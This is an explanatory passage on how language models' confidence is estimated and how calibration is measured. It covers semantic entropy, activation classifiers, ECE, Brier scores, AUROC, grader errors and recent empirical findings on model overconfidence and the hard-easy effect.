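SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

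the nat being the unit of entropy when one uses natural logarithms. The value would be 0 if all ten samples agreed, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning. If the ten sentences were all worded differently and the software skipped the grouping, it would get 2.30 here as well and overstate the uncertainty.

The result is not a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the sense defined earlier unless someone converts it into one. It also applies to the question rather than to any particular answer, so a user whose answer came from the group of six would see the same 0.90 as a user whose answer matched none of the others.

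Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), on 30 combinations of models and tasks with ten samples per question. The method's average discrimination score was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The gap with P(True) may be smaller for later models, because those tested date from 2023 and P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

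Semantic entropy misses any error that the model repeats in every sample. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the answers form one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. A fact that the model always gets right also scores 0. Simple agreement fails in the same way, because it gives the wrong answer a confidence of 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

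Grouping answers by meaning also causes errors. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) add that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers. Their alternative lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

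### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A model computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, at every token it processes. A classifier can learn to predict from them whether the model will be right. Kadavath and colleagues built an early version called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the opposite label. The researchers then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole system to predict the label from the question alone, so P(IK) gives a probability before the model writes an answer.

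On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had a discrimination score of 0.864. On a task that asked for the last word of a passage, the score was only 0.606, and nearly all the probabilities were too low. Training on this task as well raised the score to 0.853. The name can also mislead, because P(IK) predicts how often sampled answers will be right. A model that picked numbers at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four, without knowing anything about composite numbers.

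Later classifiers leave the model unchanged and learn only from its activations. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes one that reads the final layer at the last token of the answer. Such classifiers take little compute to run because they need no further text from the model, but they require access to the activations and a set of answers that people have marked right or wrong. When they fail, it is typically on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues' classifier averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Tao and colleagues describe training the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead, so that one response can replace ten.

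### Two comparisons

Tao and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence across 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, using MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. For each question, a model wrote a short explanation, the letter of its answer and a number for its confidence, and hedged if it was unsure. The researchers computed all three measures from this one response: the length-normalised token probability, the stated number, and a second model's rating of the hedging. On average, the hedging rating had the lowest calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and the best discrimination, each roughly 10% better than the next-best measure.

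This did not hold for every model. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.074, against 0.166 for hedging. Weak models also accounted for part of hedging's lead. Qwen3-0.6B, which got 25% of the questions right, had a discrimination score of 0.763 from its hedging, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.748. Small models often failed to follow the instructions. The second model gave the resulting responses low confidence, and most of those responses were wrong, so the score partly measured how well a model followed the format. The researchers also dropped 17% of responses on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

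They left sampling out of the main comparison because of its cost, but tried it on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using ten extra responses per question. The results for the smallest and largest of these were:

| Model and measure | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging words | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, calibration error | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.334 |
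| Qwen3-0.6B, discrimination | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B, calibration error | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3-32B, discrimination | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

For the larger model, agreement was clearly the best method on both measures.

The second comparison, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), used long answers to questions in science and mathematics. Twelve downloadable models wrote 685,000 responses, ten to each prompt. The average length ranged from 286 tokens for simple word problems to 2,403 for graduate-level science. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to reason about each option separately and decide whether it was correct. The researchers applied four confidence measures to the same responses, and only agreement among the final answers was well calibrated.

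Verbalized confidence mostly took a few high values that were unrelated to accuracy, although OpenAI's gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers link this to post-training, after which many models put nearly all their probability on one option. The fourth method, claim-conditioned probability, identifies which of the most likely alternatives to each token would have changed the meaning. It gives each token a confidence score and multiplies the scores, and over hundreds of tokens the product fell to nearly 0.

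The two studies favour different methods mainly because they tested different ones. Müller and colleagues did not include hedging, and Tao and colleagues' main result covers only methods that use a single response. In both studies, agreement among sampled responses did better than the model's stated confidence. Answer length matters too, since irrelevant wording affects a token-based score far more in a 2,000-token derivation than in a short explanation and a letter. Hedging is a reasonable choice for short answers when the budget allows only one response, but sampling is probably worth the money for a long derivation that ends in a number or a letter.

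Müller and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found agreement unreliable under the same conditions, after post-training and with step-by-step reasoning. Differences in measurement may explain some of the discrepancy. On the multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues' models could only judge each option right or wrong. One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy, would be perfect even for a model that was 20 percentage points overconfident at every level. However, they also plotted confidence against accuracy and report that the two were well aligned.

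The name of a method can mislead. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audited earlier comparisons and found one whose "label probability" was an estimate from ten samples, which other researchers would have called "agreement". The comparison used samples because token probabilities were unavailable.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

Agreement between responses is easy to compute when each ends in one number or letter, but a biography or a medical summary contains many claims. If it contains ten, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but that figure does not help a reader decide which claim to look up.

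Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but had little else written about them online, and gave each claim its own score. Regenerating each sentence and comparing the versions would not have worked, because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession, even if GPT-4 had high confidence in every fact.

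A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim might answer. For "She studied chemistry", it might write "What did she study?" GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software computed the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim. If the new answers were chemistry, chemistry and physics, chemistry would have a 3/4 share and physics 1/4, and the entropy would be about 0.56 nats. Each claim's uncertainty score was the average entropy across its questions.

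These scores separated true claims from false ones better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But if a system withheld more than the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

Checking each claim separately requires many new answers. The biographies averaged about seven claims each, so asking two questions per claim and generating three answers per question would take about 42 new answers for a single paragraph. Müller and colleagues tried splitting scientific answers in the same way but gave up because it often produced tens or hundreds of claims, many of them trivial, and each needed its own check.

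Derivations raise a further difficulty because their claims depend on one another. A biography can be wrong about someone's birthplace and right about their profession, but if the second step of a calculation is wrong, the steps that build on it usually are too. Asking about a step while taking the earlier ones as given tests only whether it follows from them. Every step after the mistake, including the final answer, could then get high confidence.

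## How is calibration measured, and when do the measures mislead?

To measure calibration, testers need a set of answers, a confidence for each and a verdict on whether each was right. They summarize these in a diagram or a few numbers, and the usual summaries can rank models differently. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, and it gives the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 69%.

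### The gap between confidence and accuracy

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and draws one point per bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the 0.6 bin lies on the diagonal but the 0.9 bin lies below it, at 0.75, so the model is overconfident only in its most confident answers.

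Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*_b is the number in bin *b*, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The example gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A single figure makes models easy to rank, but it doesn't show whether they are overconfident or underconfident, or at which confidence levels.

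### Scoring each answer

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence *c*ᵢ and its outcome *z*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. The example gives (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.222. For quantities such as temperature, weather forecasters use an extension called the continuous ranked probability score.

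The logarithmic score is the average of −ln *c*ᵢ for right answers and −ln(1 − *c*ᵢ) for wrong ones. It applies the pre-training loss function to whole answers instead of tokens, and is 0.662 in the example. It differs most from the Brier score when a model is certain, since a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 adds 1 to the Brier total but makes the logarithmic score infinite. This is a problem because models often state 100% confidence.

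Both scores depend on more than calibration. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard way to split the Brier score into three parts, where acc is the overall accuracy:

Brier = Σ (*n*_b / *N*)(conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ (*n*_b / *N*)(acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc).

The first part, usually called reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between bins, and is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy, and is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Together they give 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. The split is exact here because all the answers in a bin have the same confidence.

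Uncertainty is by far the largest part of the score, which is why *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against reading a low Brier score as good calibration, or comparing scores between datasets. A model that gets 99 out of 100 easy questions right and assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer has a Brier score of only 0.018, but its ECE is 0.09, the same as in the example.

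### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The discrimination score used in earlier sections is usually called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, the tester accepts every answer whose confidence is at least some threshold *t*, lowers *t* step by step, and plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area underneath equals

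AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong)

for a right and a wrong answer picked at random. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them, and 1,059 are ties, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5)/2,139 = 0.58. That is only slightly better than chance.

A risk-coverage curve shows the consequences for someone who uses only the more confident answers. For each threshold *t*,

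coverage(*t*) = share of answers with *c* ≥ *t*, and risk(*t*) = share of those answers that are wrong.

With full coverage, the risk in the example is 31%. Keeping only the answers with a confidence of 0.9 reduces coverage to 60% and risk to 25%. A hospital that can tolerate an error rate of at most 10% could see from the curve that no confidence threshold gets the risk that low. Neither this curve nor AUROC measures calibration, because both depend only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave them unchanged.

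Now suppose that the model gave the same 100 answers but attached a confidence of 0.69 to every one. Or suppose that it kept its two levels and said 0.75 instead of 0.9. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Says 0.9 or 0.6 | Always says 0.69 | Says 0.75 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2220 | 0.2139 | 0.2085 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.607 |
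| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 25% | 31% | 25% |

The model that always reports a confidence of 0.69 beats the original on ECE and on both scores, although that number doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To see that the Brier score is proper, suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected score is

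E(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Its derivative is −2*p*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*q* − *p*). This is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above, so the expected score is lowest only at *q* = *p*. The expected logarithmic score has derivative (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which changes sign at the same point.

This guarantee means only that no other report does better on average than the true probabilities, and in the table the model that outputs 0.75 or 0.6 does have the best scores. An informative model can still do worse than an uninformative one. The original model has a worse Brier score than the constant 0.69 because its overconfidence adds 0.0135, while its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones subtracts only 0.0054.

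Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that an uninformative constant forecast can get a perfect ECE even with unlimited data.

With limited data, reporting honest confidence can give a worse ECE than exaggerating it. Suppose an answer is alone in its bin, has probability *p* of being correct, and is reported with confidence *q*. The expected gap between confidence and outcome is then *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, whose derivative with respect to *q* is 1 − 2*p*. If *p* is 0.7, the derivative is negative, so the gap is smallest when *q* is 1. Reporting 1 gives an expected gap of 0.3, compared with 0.42 for the honest 0.7.

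*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a larger example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If the tester groups only identical forecasts, an honest forecaster has an ECE of at least 1/3, because no two forecasts are the same. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to zero in a large sample. Even one who always says slightly more than 0.5 scores better than the honest forecaster, despite being miscalibrated. Wider bins reduce the problem, but the paper proves that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises ECE or any of the other calibration measures then known.

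Their alternative splits the answers into two bins at a confidence threshold, adds up confidence minus outcome in each bin, squares the two totals, and averages the result over every possible threshold. Honest reporting minimises its expected value. A developer who selects or trains models on ECE may end up with one whose confidence varies little between answers, even though a language model doesn't usually choose its confidence to improve its ECE.

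### Bins and small samples

The number of bins can greatly change a model's ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and it gives them all a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE is 0. Now suppose its confidence rises to 0.501 for the right answers and falls to 0.499 for the wrong ones. With ten bins of equal width, the right and wrong answers fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the ECE rises to 0.499. With 15 bins, they share a bin, and the ECE stays at 0. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses a similar case to show that arbitrarily small changes in confidence can have a large effect on ECE.

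ECE also tends to be too high for well-calibrated models when samples are small. Suppose every answer in a bin has a 70% chance of being right and the model's confidence in each is 0.7. The observed accuracy will usually be a little above or below 70% by chance, and ECE counts either difference as error. The average difference is about 0.11 with 10 answers in the bin, 0.04 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. An ECE of 0.04 on a small test may therefore be due to chance alone.

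*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias in estimates of calibration error by simulating classifiers whose true calibration was known. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers. It also affected which method of correcting confidences scored best on each of ten image classifiers. When expected calibration error (ECE) was computed with 15 bins of equal width, the best-scoring method was the same as under the paper's best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten. The paper's own version of ECE, which uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, gave the same method for seven.

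They also found less bias when every bin holds the same number of answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses this version under the name adaptive calibration error, or ACE, which is unrelated to the ACE framework described below. Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins is small relative to the number of answers. But bins that are too wide hide real errors. If answers given with 0.61 confidence are right 69% of the time and answers given with 0.69 confidence are right 61% of the time, a bin containing equal numbers of both shows no error.

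*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. It uses one part to estimate how accuracy depends on confidence and the other to measure the calibration error, so a poor estimate can only make the result too low.

Testers can also check whether chance could explain the measured miscalibration by computing how a calibrated model would score. With 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6, a calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.04. The probability that it would get 45 or fewer of the 60 right is less than one in a thousand, so the overconfidence in the example is probably real.

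More data does not help when errors cancel between subjects, as in the earlier example of medicine and geography. Suppose the 40 answers at 0.6 include 20 on medicine, with 8 right, and 20 on geography, with 16 right. The bin adds nothing to ECE because 24 of the 40 answers are right, which matches the stated 0.6. Scoring the two subjects separately in this bin would raise the total ECE from 0.09 to 0.17.

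### Errors by the grader

All these measures require knowing which answers are right. A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, but grading free text takes judgement, which researchers usually automate. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 relied on an automatic grader. Most often the grader was another language model, but some papers used programs that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Only 14 of the 61 checked their grader against human judgements.

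A grader that is too strict makes a model appear overconfident. If it rejects a tenth of the right answers in the example, accuracy falls to 67.5% in the 0.9 bin and 54% in the 0.6 bin. The ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.159, and the 0.6 bin, which was perfectly calibrated, now appears overconfident.

Random errors make good confidence measures look worse. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a formula for a grader that gives the wrong verdict at random with probability *p*:

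measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*.

With *p* = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.82, while one of 0.5 stays the same.

Real graders' errors are not random, and their effect is harder to predict. Ilia and Aziz had people mark four small models' answers to 300 factual questions, then compared seven confidence measures using human and automatic marks. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of trivia questions, the model's stated confidence was the best measure by human marks, with an AUROC of 0.92. Automatic graders that agreed well with people lowered its AUROC by 0.11 on average, and mediocre graders lowered it by 0.22. For Qwen2.5 7B, the entropy of the sampled answers without grouping by meaning was the worst measure by human marks, at 0.67. Poor graders raised its AUROC by 0.29 on average, which usually made it rank first or second. Each of these comparisons used only 100 answers, but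 the best measures generally lost more AUROC than the others.

Graders that agreed about equally well with people could still produce different rankings, depending on whether their mistakes fell on high-confidence or low-confidence answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects average scores using a sample marked by people. If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones in that sample, a measured accuracy of 62.1% implies a true accuracy of 0.621/0.9 = 69%. This corrects the accuracy but not necessarily the AUROC. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend computing the confidence results from both human and automatic marks on a small sample.

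### Comparing models of different accuracy

Researchers often use ECE or the Brier score to claim that larger models, or models that reason before answering, are better calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that such comparisons are unfair because both measures improve when a model simply gets more answers right. If two models state a confidence of 1 for every answer, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.5 and 0.2, even though neither model's confidence shows which of its answers are wrong.

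More generally, if every answer has confidence *q* and accuracy is *a*, then

ECE = |*a* − *q*| and Brier = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*).

For an overconfident model with *q* above 0.5, both fall as *a* rises. The same thing happens when confidence varies. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence in its right answers and μ₀ its average confidence in its wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin,

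ECE = μ₀ − *a*(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

With μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₀ = 0.90, the ECE is 0.425 at 50% accuracy and 0.14 at 80%.

The researchers' framework, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), repeats each comparison in three ways:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so their accuracy is identical. A median of 78% of the questions remained.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every answer but reweights those of the more accurate model. If the models' accuracies are *a*_A and *a*_B, with *a*_A the higher, each of model A's right answers counts *a*_B/*a*_A times and each wrong one (1 − *a*_B)/(1 − *a*_A) times.
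- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of one answer from each model. It tests how well they judge given answers, including whether they favour their own.

Yang and colleagues tested three pairs of small and large models and five pairs that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. All were downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families. The tests used five sets of questions and three kinds of confidence: stated numbers, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. These are the ECEs of stated confidence for two pairs on 1,500 trivia questions:

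| Model | Accuracy | Raw | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.270 | 0.328 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.7% | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.400 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 45.3% | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.452 | 0.403 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 60.3% | 0.338 | 0.402 | 0.474 | 0.325 |

The larger model and the thinking model have clearly lower raw expected calibration error (ECE) than their smaller and non-thinking counterparts. Both rankings reverse with distribution alignment. The models in each pair are almost equal with instance alignment, while the larger model and the thinking model still do better with candidate alignment.

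Such reversals were common but far from universal. In comparisons of small and large models, between 0% and 53% of the rankings reversed, depending on the measure, the kind of confidence and the type of alignment. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models, the rate reached 60% for stated confidence under distribution alignment and 65% for agreement among samples under candidate alignment. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points. Some large models also remained better calibrated than smaller ones. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, for example, the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE at least 0.15 lower than the 8B model's under all three alignments.

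Chance explains some of the reversals. At least one alignment changed the ECE winner in 86 of 120 comparisons, but there were three opportunities for a reversal in each comparison. Counting only reversals where both the raw and the aligned differences were statistically clear reduced the number to 31. For the Brier score, the number fell from 84 to 45.

There is also reason to doubt that the aligned figures measure calibration. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is risky to select or weight forecasts by what later happened. If people judge economists only on years with a crash, an economist who predicts a crash every year does best. The paper also shows that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper. Instance alignment selects answers by whether they were right, and distribution alignment weights them by the same criterion.

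The effect can be large. A model that is right 71.7% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.717 is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 41.4% would raise its ECE from 0 to 0.303. On these questions, Qwen2.5-72B's stated confidence is closer to its accuracy than the 7B model's is, which is what matters to someone who acts on that confidence. The table therefore doesn't show that the 72B model is worse calibrated in the ordinary sense.

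Yang and colleagues' results are better evidence against a different claim, that the larger model is better at recognising its own mistakes. On the questions that both Qwen2.5 models got right or both got wrong, the larger one's confidence was no better. AUROC is a simpler check on that claim, because it depends only on how a model's confidence is distributed over its right answers and over its wrong ones, not on how often it is right. Comparing models by AUROC isn't perfectly fair either, because the questions that a stronger model still gets wrong are probably harder to recognise as doubtful.

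### Which measures to report together

A report on calibration needs at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination, alongside accuracy. For medical prediction models, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends a reliability diagram and AUROC. It lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as acceptable but not essential, because it favors assessing calibration and discrimination separately.

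*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends reporting a proper score together with the part of it that measures calibration. In the running example, the original model's Brier score of 0.2220 includes 0.0135 for miscalibration. Without it, the score would be 0.2085. The constant 0.69 has no miscalibration, so its score stays at 0.2139. The original model's confidence is therefore more useful, and its values mainly need correcting.

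Testers of language models can reasonably follow both recommendations. The reliability diagram should show the number of answers in each bin, so that readers don't mistake chance variation for miscalibration. ECE is a convenient summary of the diagram if the report states how the tester chose the bins and what a perfectly calibrated model would score on the same number of answers. If users can decline to act on doubtful answers, a risk-coverage curve is more useful than AUROC alone, because it shows how many answers they would have to give up to reach an acceptable error rate. Benchmarks that score abstention also let the model itself decline to answer.

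Reporting results separately for medicine, law and other subjects where errors can do serious harm helps keep overconfidence in one subject from cancelling out underconfidence in another, provided each subject has enough questions. For free-text answers, the report should also state how often the automated grader agreed with human graders, and whether the ranking of models or confidence measures stayed the same when humans did the grading.

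## How well calibrated are current language models?

The language models tested so far are overconfident on average, but the size of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The same model can be overconfident on one test and underconfident on another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) shows this most clearly, with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses before they had the results.

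### Eleven models on six tests

Five of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The other six were chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On most tests, the researchers asked the models for a short explanation, an answer and a probability that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the probability for the option the model chose. Overall, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

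The gap varied a lot between tests. These are the averages over the 11 models:

| Test | Task | Right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT English | Questions about a passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Estimating lifespans | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 52% | 69% |

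For HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the researchers gave each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence across all the answers was 96%, while o3's was 54%, close to the share that were correct.

How hard a test is depends on the model. Four of the eleven models got at least 95% of the logic puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, so it was overconfident by 50 percentage points, while o3 got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. These results cover only the 86 of the original 230 puzzles that every model answered in a usable format, but gaps this large can't be due to chance.

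Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by confidence that follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose a model's confidence is 75% when its accuracy is 75%, and changes half as much as its accuracy does. On a test where it gets 95% right, its confidence is 85%, so it is underconfident by 10 points. On one where it gets 35% right, its confidence is 55%, so it is overconfident by 20 points, even though it has no general bias toward overconfidence. Some of the effect is also arithmetic, because a model that gets 96% right can be overconfident by at most 4 points on average but underconfident by far more.

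### Estimating how long people will live

The six tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty is the cause. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model guesses the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Questions with a 20-year margin are much easier than those with a 1-year margin.

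Nobody has to wait for the person to die, because US life tables give the true probability. If the person has reached age *a* and the model guesses *g* with a margin of *r* years, the probability that the guess is close enough is

*p* = Σ *S*ᵢ *q*ᵢ, summed over the ages *i* from *g* − *r* to *g* + *r*.

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance that someone aged *a* lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The researchers compared *p* with the model's stated confidence. Even perfect guesses would have had an average *p* of 56.8%.

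With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models became less confident as the questions got harder, but their confidence fell much less than the true probability did.

LifeEval also avoids the problem of comparing models of different accuracy, because almost all the models tested guessed about equally well. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with an average confidence of 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with an average confidence of 53.4%. Their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.267 and 0.025, respectively. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48).

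Some of the reasoning models may have recalled the life tables from their training data. A language model used as a judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses with no sign of recall. Recall also wasn't necessary for good calibration, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 clearly used the tables in only one response and had an ECE of 0.040.

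### The trouble with a single figure

A model's measured overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. On SciQ, the 11 models were underconfident by about 5 points on average, and on BoolQ they were overconfident by about 10. A test with two SciQ questions for every BoolQ question would bring the average gap almost to zero, although the models would still be miscalibrated on both kinds. The overall gap of 9 points in Michael and colleagues' study also depends on the tests they chose. Testers should therefore report results for easy and hard questions separately, just as they should for different subjects.

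Other studies have found the same effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reported underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones, and found that models' confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's does. Asking for the confidence separately from the answer improved calibration on the hard tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on standard and hard tasks, and all 12 were more overconfident on the hard ones. The version of Claude in that study was 2.5 points underconfident on the standard tasks and 19.6 points overconfident on the hard ones. On the standard tasks, every model except Claude gave ratings closer to its real accuracy when asked to rate its ability to do the task than when asked to rate its confidence.

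*ConfidenceBench*, which tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, covers somewhat newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, so the best models are at least comparable with one person working under those conditions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this finding rests on a gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude that is too small to show at three decimal places. The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, is more convincing. It scored 0.367, far worse than random guessing, and most of its confidences were either near 25% or above 80%.

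A quarter of the questions were close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. The better models were underconfident on these, which is the reverse of the hard-easy effect. They usually reported 25% confidence, the chance of a blind guess, but were right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the book questions in the same test, which looked answerable because they asked for a particular word from a well-known text. Models may therefore handle questions that are obviously beyond them better than questions that look familiar.

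### Humanity's Last Exam

The most alarming calibration figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. Models have since become far more accurate on it, and higher accuracy by itself tends to reduce calibration error. A revised set of 1,000 questions is now in wider use, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, scores it only for accuracy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

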